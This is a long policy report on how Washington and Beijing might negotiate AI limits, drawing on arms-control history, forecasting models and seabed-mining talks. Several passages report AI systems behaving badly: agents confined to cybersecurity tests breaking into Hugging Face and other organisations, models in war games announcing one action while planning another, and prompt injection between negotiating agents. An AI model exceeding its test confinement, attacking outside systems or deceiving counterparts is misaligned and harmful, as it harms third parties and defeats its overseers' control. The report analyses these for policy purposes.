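These are famous cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate the odds that a shock will lead to a treaty. But most of the quick agreements built on earlier work. The United States and Britain had presented their draft ban on all but underground nuclear tests two months before the missile crisis. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents, and government experts turned them into a binding convention over the summer.

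Governments set a timetable for an ozone protocol before the shock of the ozone hole. In March 1985, the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention also asked for a protocol on ozone-destroying gases, if possible by 1987. British scientists published their discovery of the hole two months later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Montreal negotiators did not discuss the hole because scientists had not yet established its cause. It probably still worried voters and ministers, but it was not the only reason for the agreement.

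The Baruch Plan shows that a frightening problem and a ready proposal are not enough to produce an agreement. American officials had worked out in detail how an international authority could own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under his version, no country could veto punishments, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained in the final vote that December and tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States was reluctant to give up its monopoly, and Stalin expected to end that monopoly himself, so there may never have been terms that both preferred to no deal.

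Speed also depended on how much governments had to give up. The 1963 test ban let the superpowers go on testing underground. The Chernobyl convention required governments to report accidents but put no limits on reactors, and a convention on reactor safety took until 1994. The Security Council resolution of September 2001 was demanding, but the Council's 15 members could impose it on all other countries.

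How long an agreement seems to have taken depends heavily on the starting date. The nuclear test ban took more than nine years if counted from March 1954, when fallout from an American test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years if counted from 1974, when two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone.

A working channel for AI incidents would require little of governments, so an agreement within five to eight months is plausible. A limit on training would place a much heavier burden on companies, so the Montreal Protocol is the closer comparison, though the ozone negotiators already had a framework treaty. If a training limit also took twenty-eight months, counted from the announcement of the US–China dialogue in September 2026, it would be agreed in late January 2029, days after Trump's term ends.

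### Incidents and pauses in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 were much smaller shocks than Chernobyl. In July, OpenAI agents that the company meant to confine to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

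OpenAI paused some of its training twice, in August and September. It also dropped a planned October release, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in safety tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By 4 December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out, and thezvi was comparing it with its rivals in *AI #197*.

Anthropic's slowdown is more deliberate. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Its head, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay. On 30 November he proposed rules for Congress to adopt. Amodei is most worried about recursive self-improvement,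 in which AI models build their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that under his plan, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for that purpose. Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his own company. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down isn't enough. After Amodei's first essay in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry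 should police itself.

Competitors did not wait for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The pauses show that a developer can stop training and start again, which any limit would require. But they were short and each company chose its own terms, so they are weak evidence that governments are ready to negotiate a limit.

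### What governments did next

The White House announced the incident channel with China about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. That was faster than the 1963 hotline agreement, although nobody has shown that the attack prompted it. The hotline agreement specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, while the AI channel still had no public terms eight weeks after its announcement. At home, the administration's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amodei welcomed it but, according to InfoCom, warned that a single company breaking such promises could put the public at risk. He was still asking Congress for mandatory testing at the end of November.

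American politics has changed since October. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. In mid-November, a series of outages disrupted banks, Microsoft's services and more than 18,000 flights. According to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026), experts think companies probably caused the outages by rushing to patch software flaws, which AI tools make easier to find. The top US intelligence official blamed maintenance and technical changes and denied there had been an attack. News broke on 19 November that Trump had fired his cyber director, and the next day he announced the joint guardrails with Xi.

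In September Trump wanted to leave AI as it was. By late November he was saying it "may be too super", as KJZZ reported, and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The outages and the election may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted something to show for his trip. He also told a reporter that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and a serious cap on training might well do that.

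In Kingdon's terms, Trump now partly recognises a problem. Proposals exist, including the MIRI draft treaty and Amodei's waiting period, but neither government has publicly adopted one as a basis for talks. OpenAI has also suggested measuring the pace of progress by how well its models predict text before any further training.

The politics are mixed. Because the president's party will control neither house, an AI agreement that needed a majority in both would require Democratic votes. Some Democrats want more than Trump is likely to offer. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, wrote in November that Congress must pause advanced AI development and that this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA. Others might not want to give Trump a diplomatic success. The two leaders also treat the relationship as personal, which gives little assurance about how their successors would act. Trump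 told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", The Straits Times reported.

### How delay makes limits harder to check

Verification tools may not be ready until 2032, even if governments start serious work on them in 2027. Meanwhile, better algorithms would make forbidden training possible at smaller and less visible sites.

A site with 1,000 H100 chips is hard to pick out by satellite and would need 79 years to reach a cap of 10^27 operations. The table shows how long the same site would take to train an equally capable model after some years of algorithmic progress.

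| Delay | If efficiency doubles each year | If it triples | If it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 years | 79 years | 79 years |
| 1 year | 40 years | 26 years | 13 years |
| 3 years | 10 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 4 months | 4 days |

With threefold gains, governments that spent five years perfecting their devices would then have to find sites they could safely have ignored at the start. The table leaves out improvements in chips, which would make the problem worse. But it may overstate the problem, because part of the gain from better algorithms appears only in very large training runs.

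Scher and colleagues also worry that during a delay, AI chips could spread to more places, more companies could learn to make them, and AI that does AI research could speed up AI development. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automating that research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI couldn't yet build its successor unaided but might be able to soon. Nobody has a good record on such forecasts, but most of the 2028 to 2033 range falls before or around when the verification tools might be ready.

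A technical surprise could also make some verification tools less useful. In early December, thezvi reported that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and that they and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption methods. The details were still unclear. AI chips would use secret keys to prove their identity and location to inspectors. If the advances weaken the codes behind those keys, engineers will have to replace the codes before inspectors can rely on the chips.

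The United States and the Soviet Union let a similar chance pass around 1970, when the United States was about to deploy MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads for different targets. Until flight tests were complete, each side could have checked the other's compliance with a ban by watching its launches. Afterwards, an outsider couldn't tell how many warheads a missile carried. The US Senate voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for both countries to suspend deployment. But in the SALT talks, the United States proposed a ban with inspections that the Soviet Union was bound to refuse, and the Soviet Union proposed one that would have let testing continue. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that summer. The Soviet Union had its own within about five years, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that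 he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would mean.

### When one side pulls ahead

American officials were reluctant to ban MIRVs, which let one missile strike several targets, partly because the United States was ahead. Oran Young, a scholar of environmental treaties, argued that negotiators find it easier to agree on fair rules when they can't tell how those rules will affect them. If neither Washington nor Beijing knew who would lead in 2030, each might want an agreement it could accept if it fell behind. This uncertainty helps only if both governments admit it.

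Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants to protect that lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to use the extra time to develop AI more carefully. That might work for a while. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a pause that both countries observed but did not enforce on others might last a couple of years.

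The waiting period could gradually use up the American lead. If American developers had to wait 60 to 90 days with each new generation of models and Chinese developers did not, the seven-month lead that Finke estimates would be gone by the third or fourth generation. This is a worst case, since developers could keep doing research with their older models. But the American rule would give Washington a stronger reason each year to ask Beijing to adopt the same one. China, meanwhile, might become less interested in agreeing, because it would be catching up without a deal.

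Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants export controls, which give Beijing a reason to delay talks until its own chips are better. These aims are in tension but not necessarily inconsistent, because China might accept an incident channel or shared tests on terms it would refuse for a cap.

### Signing something weak now, or waiting

Governments could sign a weak agreement soon, or wait to negotiate a strong one until they have better tools and are perhaps more afraid. Invented numbers help show what the choice depends on. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3 percent a year with no deal and 0.5 percent a year with a well-verified one. Suppose also that the well-verified deal takes five years to prepare and then has an even chance of success. A government that waits for it faces a 21 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years.

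A weak deal today that cut the yearly risk to 2 percent would lower the ten-year risk to 18 percent, even if no stronger deal followed. But a loosely defined incident channel might only cut the yearly risk to 2.8 percent, in which case it would be worth having only if the chance of a strong deal later stayed above 37 percent. The value of a deal that does little by itself therefore depends mainly on whether it makes a stronger one more or less likely.

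Past agreements differ in how quickly a limited first treaty led to a stronger one. The Vienna Convention on ozone set no limits, but the Montreal Protocol, which did, followed within two and a half years. The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, but governments did not adopt a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force.

People who favour waiting can argue that nobody yet knows which limits would help, and that an agreement with poor tools for checking compliance could collapse after a false accusation. Leaders may also refuse a serious agreement until a disaster happens. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was describing military AI, and he wanted governments to work out beforehand how such errors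 could start or widen a war, rather than wait for one to happen.

A disaster might not lead to restraint. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. An AI disaster that looked like proof of the technology's power could prompt a similar rush. If the disaster were the theft or escape of a model, a limit on training would come too late to deal with that model.

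Talking early is the least demanding step. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis occurs. Governments could also fund verification research before they agree on anything. Baker and colleagues point out that investment, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat verification devices will determine whether leaders eventually have "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

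Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but they want measures ready for when leaders decide to act. Their draft comes with a staged plan that builds from present conditions to the full agreement. Stages make sense because whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, while the devices need years. The risk is that one of the two governments stops after an easy stage, as the superpowers did in 1963. The negotiators could make that harder by setting dates at the start for the later stages, much as the Vienna conference did when it asked for a protocol by 1987.

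## Estimating what the other side would accept

A negotiator who knows the other side's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept, can tell whether a deal is possible and how hard to push for a better one. Governments rarely know this value, but the United States came close in December 1921, when it was reading Japan's telegrams during the Washington Naval Conference.

### What codebreakers learned in 1921 and 1930

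The United States, Britain and Japan were negotiating the relative sizes of their battleship fleets. Japan insisted on seven tons for every ten held by each of the others, who wanted to limit it to six. On 28 November Tokyo cabled its delegates that they could accept six if pressed. A small American codebreaking bureau led by Herbert Yardley decoded and translated the message on 2 December. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes then only had to keep pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later.

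The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons, so the difference between six and seven was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships it permitted. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide a war. But Hughes might have got the same ratio without the telegram. The U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* points out that the Americans and British had strong bargaining positions and The New York Times had guessed how far Japan would go.

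In 1921 the telegram mainly helped the United States take a larger share, at Japan's expense, of a deal that was likely anyway. Knowing the other side's position can also help both sides, by preventing a needless breakdown or revealing a trade that both would welcome.

The Washington negotiations produced such a trade. According to the telegram text that Yardley later published, Tokyo told its delegates to link the lower ratio to a freeze or reduction of defences in the Pacific. The Americans also learned of this link by asking. Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese foreign minister would yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement that covered fortifications. The final treaty froze most Pacific fortifications. The freeze was valuable to Japan because the American fleet would struggle to fight so far from home without strong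 bases. The United States gave up little, because Congress was reluctant to pay for those bases.

The London Naval Conference of 1930 is a better example of avoiding a breakdown. British codebreakers read the messages of every foreign delegation. During two tense months without a result, they could see that politicians in Tokyo wanted a deal and intended to make their admirals accept it. This reassured the British negotiators that waiting was safe.

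Japan again wanted a 70 percent ratio, this time for cruisers and other lighter ships. Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, suggested that the United States keep its right to 18 heavy cruisers but not start building three of them until the treaty period ended. The Americans would keep their ratio on paper, and Japan would have almost 70 percent while the treaty lasted. *United States Cryptologic History* judges that Craigie might have arranged this trade without the decoded messages, but with much more difficulty.

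At an earlier naval conference, in Geneva in 1927, Britain was reading the main American and Japanese codes. The talks still failed, because Britain wanted more cruisers than any American government would pay to match.

### Turning expert opinion into a forecast

A government that can't read the other side's negotiating instructions has to infer what that side would accept. One way is to ask specialists a few narrow questions and combine their answers with a formula. The American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has done this for governments and companies since the 1980s.

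His method starts with a scale for the issue. For inspections of AI data centres, 0 could mean no inspectors and 100 could mean inspectors anywhere at any time. Specialists then list everyone who might affect the decision and estimate what position each takes, how much influence each could have if they tried, and how important the issue is to them. The table gives invented estimates for China.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Importance of the issue |
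|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Armed forces | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Foreign ministry | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| AI companies | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The simplest forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = sum of (influence × importance × position) ÷ sum of (influence × importance)

The forecast here is 31. If the armed forces cared much less about the issue, so that their importance score fell from 90 to 30, the forecast would rise to 38. A negotiator could therefore look for terms that exclude military sites.

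Bueno de Mesquita's original model adds bargaining. It asks whether each actor would gain by challenging each of the others. If A challenges B, the result is worth this much to A:

S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

S is how much the issue matters to B, and it also serves as the chance that B resists. P is A's chance of winning if B resists, and U is how much A values each result. If S is 0.9, P is 0.4, and A values winning at 1 and losing at 0, a challenge has an expected value of 0.46 to A. A will challenge B if that is more than the value it expects from leaving B alone.

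*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes a more complicated version. Specialists also estimate each actor's resolve, on a scale from 0 for someone who refuses any compromise to 100 for someone who would accept anything to get a deal. Actors don't know which of the others would rather coerce than compromise, or which would fight back, but they learn from each round. With four actors, the program works through 12 two-player games per round. Each actor then moves to a weighted average of the credible proposals it has received. The program stops when it projects that the actors would on average do worse by continuing. Bueno de Mesquita calls this stopping rule and some of his other rules arbitrary.

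### Was the model right 90 percent of the time?

The best-known claim for the original model is that it was right about 90 percent of the time. This figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who helped test the model. In an article from the Hoover Institution, he says that the CIA tried it on "scores of issues" and made the forecasts before the events. Bueno de Mesquita cites Feder's evaluations for a much larger number of cases, more than 1,700.

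Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time, which would mean the formula added nothing. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out Feder's other results. By Feder's count, the model was exactly right in about 60 percent of cases, twice as often as the analysts, and it was right where the two disagreed.

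Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of these assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. A forecast that a government will "make some concessions" is much easier to get right than a forecast of which concessions it will make. A negotiator therefore can't infer much from the 90 percent figure about whether the model could have identified Japan's fallback in 1921.

### The European Union test

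Decisions in the European Union (EU) allow a more open test. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues collected expert estimates of each member's position on 162 disputed issues, scaled from 0 to 100, and compared the forecasts of many bargaining models with the actual decisions. Bueno de Mesquita reports that Christopher Achen's chapter in the book, *Evaluating political decision-making models*, found that the weighted average did as well as any of the more complex models, or better.

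Bueno de Mesquita later ran his new model on the same issues. The table shows each method's average distance from the actual decision, assuming every member has equal influence.

| Method | All 162 issues | 37 issues with no earlier EU policy | 9 other issues with estimates of resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita's new model | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| His original model | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
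| Weighted average | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
| Position of the middle member | 28.2 | 19.8 | 29.4 |

An error of 22 or 23 points is large. Always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25 if the decisions were spread evenly along the scale, though more if many were at the ends.

Bueno de Mesquita says the EU is a hard test for his models, which are meant for contests where the sides might coerce each other. EU members cooperate and trade favours across many issues. The 37 issues without an earlier policy are closer to such contests, and the new model did better than the weighted average on them. It did best on the nine issues with estimates of resolve. When he replaced those estimates with 50 for everyone, the average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2. This suggests that resolve matters, but the model's three-point lead over the weighted average comes from only nine issues and could easily be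 luck.

Other researchers have used the EU data to test different models. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Gerald Schneider, Daniel Finke and Stefanie Bailer (2010) found that the best model took account of how much each member cared about an issue. Its average error over the 162 issues was 19.5. But in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, Slapin argues that the expert estimates contain too much error for the data to distinguish between most of the models.

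Models may also fail because they get the no-deal outcome wrong. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* looked at reforms between 1997 and 2013, when failure to agree would have been very damaging. A model based on compromise again did well, as did a model based on the EU's formal procedures once it included that damage.

The main lesson for an AI negotiator is to collect the estimates carefully and start with the average. In *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita himself calls expert knowledge the sensible starting place. But the EU tests cover only decisions that governments made, so they can't show whether a model would predict a refusal. An average of 31 for Beijing also doesn't mean Beijing would accept 31 or reject 35. And because the United States and China can each block a deal alone, averaging their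 positions wouldn't show whether either would sign.

### Acting out the negotiation

Green preferred role-play, which he calls simulated interaction. He gives each participant a role and a short description of a conflict, and the group acts out the negotiation. He uses the players' decision as the forecast. The method might work because people find it hard to think through several rounds of offers and reactions in their heads.

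*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared three ways of forecasting decisions in conflicts: game theory, unaided judgement and role-play. It used eight real conflicts, disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. They included a nurses' pay dispute, a company takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. Participants chose from a list of possible decisions. The 23 game theorists made 102 forecasts and got 31 percent right. Students using their own judgement got 32 percent of 357 forecasts right. Of the 105 role-play forecasts, 62 percent were right.

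Experts on conflict did no better than the game theorists. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on the same eight conflicts. The experts were right about a third of the time, little better than the novices or guessing. In related experiments, people who first listed similar past conflicts and rated how similar they were got 45 percent right.

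These results are the best evidence in favour of any of the methods, but eight conflicts is a small number. If role-play happened to suit two or three of them, that alone would make dozens of forecasts correct. Most of the conflicts were also commercial or domestic, and a student can probably imagine being a nurse who wants higher pay more easily than being a Chinese general who must decide whether to let Americans into a data centre. Former officials who had negotiated with the other country would make better players, and a government could run several groups separately to see whether they reached the same result.

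### Language models as simulated counterparts

A language model can play a negotiator thousands of times in a day, at little cost. Such a simulated counterpart helps one side prepare, whereas an AI mediator would work for both sides. Research so far has shown more about how the models behave than about how well they predict what governments will do.

The largest study of AI bargaining is a competition organised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants wrote instructions for AI agents, which bargained with each other in well over 100,000 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) used another model, GPT-4.5, to score the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents were better at claiming value for themselves. This fits older research on human negotiators. But warmth may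 not have caused the extra deals, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

The competition assigned each agent its preferences. A model simulating Beijing would have to infer Beijing's preferences from public text, which is the difficult part. If Xi has never told anyone which inspections he would accept, that text can't contain the answer.

Models may also treat countries differently. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a study by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B also recommended escalation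 significantly more than the other four models.

If that tendency carried over to a simulated negotiation, a model playing Beijing might concede too easily. But the CSIS team asked what countries should do, not what they would do, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Researchers are still developing ways to measure such bias, as in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026).

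Simulated crises have produced strange results even with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes announced one action while planning another. Real leaders have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Payne's scenarios may have been harsher than most of those crises, but the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to treat the models' choices as forecasts.

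None of these studies compared a model's choices with what diplomats decided in a real negotiation. Two earlier studies came closer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) gave models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many specific actions, and could be more aggressive. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) had models re-enact the outbreak of both world wars with the countries' names hidden, though a model trained on many accounts of 1914 may still recognise the events.

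A fair test would use negotiations that took place after the model's training data ended, and compare the model's forecasts with those from a weighted average and from human role-play. Researchers would need about 170 decisions for each method to reliably distinguish one that is right 60 percent of the time from one that is right 45 percent of the time. Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI will never produce that many, so the test would have to include trade, fishing and other subjects.

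Until someone runs such a test, a model is probably most useful for suggesting objections. An American negotiator could ask it for 20 reasons why a Chinese official might reject a camera in a data centre, then ask specialists which ones are real. The specialists could dismiss a silly suggestion in a few minutes, while a wrong estimate of the chance that China would accept could lead the negotiator to drop a good proposal.

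### Which inspections would Beijing or Washington refuse?

A negotiator should start by dividing inspection into separate terms, because a government may accept some and refuse others. The evidence about each is mostly indirect. Neither government has publicly said which inspections of AI it would allow.

| Term | Evidence about Beijing | Evidence about Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in civilian data centres | It lets international inspectors into chemical plants, but a count would show how well American export controls are working | It also lets inspectors into chemical plants, though an owner can insist on a warrant |
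| Rechecking records at a neutral data centre abroad | No close precedent | Congress banned inspectors from sending chemical samples out of the country |
| Inspectors in chip factories | They would see how many good chips China can make, which Washington wants to limit | Taiwan makes most of its advanced chips, so much of the burden would fall there |
| Short-notice visits to military data centres | The armed forces would have to cooperate | Congress let the president refuse chemical inspections that might threaten national security |

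The American law in the table implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. It is better evidence than a speech, because Congress wrote it knowing it might weaken the treaty and encourage other countries to make similar exceptions. It suggests that Washington would refuse short-notice visits to military sites, and would more readily accept a neutral data centre if it were on American soil.

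China would probably refuse to let inspectors into its chip factories unless it got a large concession on export controls. Counting chips in civilian data centres looks like the easiest term for both sides to accept. China could still refuse because of what a count would reveal about the export controls, so the negotiator might offer to have inspectors report only whether each site was within its limit.

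A refusal in the talks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that would accept a proposal may still say no at first to get better terms. Suppose the negotiator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing would really reject cameras, and a 70 percent chance that it would say no at first even if it would accept them. After hearing a no, the negotiator should raise the estimate of a real rejection only from 40 to 49 percent.

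Negotiators can learn more by offering a choice. The Americans could propose two packages that they value equally, such as cameras with a few extra chip licences, or a full gateway recording all data traffic with many extra licences. If Beijing chose the first package or asked to change only the second, the Americans would learn which terms it objected to without asking for its reservation value. They would have to be willing to sign either package.

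How much to ask for also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an intrusive inspection is worth 8 to the Americans and a modest one is worth 5, and they think Beijing has a 40 percent chance of accepting the first and an 80 percent chance of accepting the second. If a refusal ends the talks, the modest proposal is better, with an expected value of 4 against 3.2. If they can ask for the intrusive inspection first and then fall back, the expected value rises to 5.2, assuming Beijing would accept the modest version whenever it would accept the intrusive one. An error in the estimate therefore does the most harm when the first refusal is final. If the chance of Beijing accepting the intrusive inspection was really 60 percent, a negotiator with only one try would have asked for too little.

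### How estimates go wrong

A government may not have decided what it would accept. Trump says he and Xi have not defined their minimal guardrails, so a precise estimate of either leader's limit would probably be wrong. In 1930 the civilians and naval officers in Japan's delegation hid messages from each other. For several weeks British codebreakers understood the two factions better than either understood the other, but they couldn't tell which would win. British and American diplomats then pressed Tokyo to decide, which irritated the Japanese politicians who already favoured the deal.

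Intelligence can also arrive late or make a small danger look large. During the same conference, the British took more than a month to decode a message in which the Japanese navy threatened to wreck the talks. They also read that a French diplomat in Tokyo was encouraging Japan to hold out, and feared that the French government was behind him. But he was acting without authority, and the Japanese foreign minister had already dismissed his ideas.

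A government that knows how its rival makes forecasts can try to mislead it. If every Chinese actor in the earlier example publicly took a position ten points tougher, the weighted average would fall from 31 to 21, though nobody's real position had changed. Simulated counterparts that learn from public text have the same weakness, because a government can publish as many tough articles as it likes. Some entrants in the MIT competition tried something more direct, prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains hidden or disguised instructions for the other side's model. A negotiating team that fed Beijing's documents into its own model would have to guard against such instructions.

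Both sides could also make the same mistake. Suppose each government uses a model to predict whether the other would accept chip counts, and each model wrongly predicts a refusal in 20 percent of cases where the other would accept. Either side can make the proposal, so they miss the deal only if both models are wrong. That happens 4 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if the models always make the same errors. Models trained on much the same text could well make nearly the same errors. Specialists who have dealt with the other government in person may be wrong too, but probably in different ways.

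Confidence is a poor guide to which estimates to trust. According to innovations-report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, the experts that Green and Armstrong tested were right in 28 percent of their 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41 percent of their 35 low-confidence ones. The gap could be chance in samples this small, but the experts showed no sign of knowing more when they were confident. A negotiating team could write down its predictions before each round and check them afterwards. If Beijing accepted half of the terms that the team had given a 90 percent chance of being rejected, the team would know to ask for more.

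The estimates are dangerous to keep, because to simulate a negotiation a team has to write down its own limits as well as its guesses about the other side's. A rival that stole the file would know the team's limits, as Hughes knew Japan's in 1921. The theft of a model set up for the talks could be just as damaging.

An advantage gained from secret knowledge can be lost if the secret later gets out. The State Department stopped funding Yardley's bureau in 1929, and in 1931 he published a book about its work. According to *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved, 2023), the American and British codebreaking agencies never trusted him again. The damage was worse in Japan. *United States Cryptologic History* argues that news of the codebreaking, and of the pressure on Tokyo in 1930, discredited the naval treaties and the liberal politicians who had made them. An American negotiator who used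 China's stolen negotiating instructions to get a stricter AI limit could lose the whole agreement if Beijing found out.

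## Technical work shared by negotiating sides

A government that studies a problem alone can't easily use the results to persuade a rival, because the rival will suspect the government of choosing assumptions that suit it. Analysis that both sides trust might avoid this suspicion. Such analysis helped in negotiations over seabed mining and acid rain. A joint study got the nuclear test-ban talks started, but new data later helped to block them.

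### A mining model in the Law of the Sea talks

In the 1970s, about 160 countries were negotiating a treaty on the oceans. One dispute was over what companies should pay to mine manganese nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed outside any country's waters. The money would go to a new International Seabed Authority acting for all countries. Industrial countries wanted low payments and developing countries wanted high ones. Nobody had ever run such a mine.

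Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the group on financial terms, wrote in a May 1978 memorandum that the financial experts could not continue without agreed assumptions. They took their assumptions from a cost model by J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The model estimated that a mine would cost about $560 million to develop and $100 million a year to run, and would bring in about $260 million a year from metal sales.

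Delegates could use these figures to calculate what any proposal would mean in dollars. In Koh's example, subtracting running costs from $260 million leaves $160 million, and subtracting a tenth of the development cost leaves a yearly profit of $104 million. If the Authority took half, it would get $52 million a year. But the industrial countries said that much of the profit came from transporting and processing the metal, which only national governments could tax. If mining accounted for 20 percent of the profit, the Authority's half would be only $10.4 million. Delegates' figures for the mining share ranged from 20 to 100 percent, and they couldn't use the model to determine which was fair.

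Norway's delegate later compared the rival proposals using the model.

| Proposal | Total payment to the Authority per mine |
|---|---|
| India | $1,772 million |
| Norway, first version | $1,280 million |
| Norway, compromise | $981 million |
| Soviet Union | $484 million |
| United States | $420 million |
| Japan | Under $300 million |
| European Community | $75–315 million |

The model also calculated the miner's internal rate of return, in effect the yearly interest the investment would earn. A company would have earned about 6.7 percent after American taxes under India's proposal and 15.3 percent under Norway's compromise.

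Norway's compromise let a company pay either a small charge on its metal plus a share of its profit, or a larger charge alone. The larger charge brought the Authority only $702 million, yet the company's return was still 15.3 percent, because it had to pay more of the money early. At that rate, a dollar paid ten years later costs a company only 24 cents today. The Authority would also receive the charge whether or not the mine was profitable. The Soviet Union preferred a charge alone and the Western countries preferred to include a share of profit, so letting each miner choose removed one dispute.

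In August 1979, Koh proposed new terms and tested them on six sets of assumptions about costs, ore and metal prices, according to conference records published by the United Nations (1980). With profit-sharing, the Authority's income ranged from about $260 million to $2 billion, and the miner's return from 6 to 24 percent. Koh made the terms adjust to the miner's return. The Authority's share of profit would rise with the return, and the charge on metal would rise from 2 to 4 percent in a mine's later years but fall back to 2 percent in any year when the return was below 15 percent. Delegates who expected different metal prices could accept the same terms without agreeing on a forecast.

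Koh also dropped the fixed figure of 35 percent for mining's share of profit. The share would instead depend on how much of the company's investment went into mining, with a minimum of 25 percent for a typical project. The convention that governments adopted in 1982 kept these rates.

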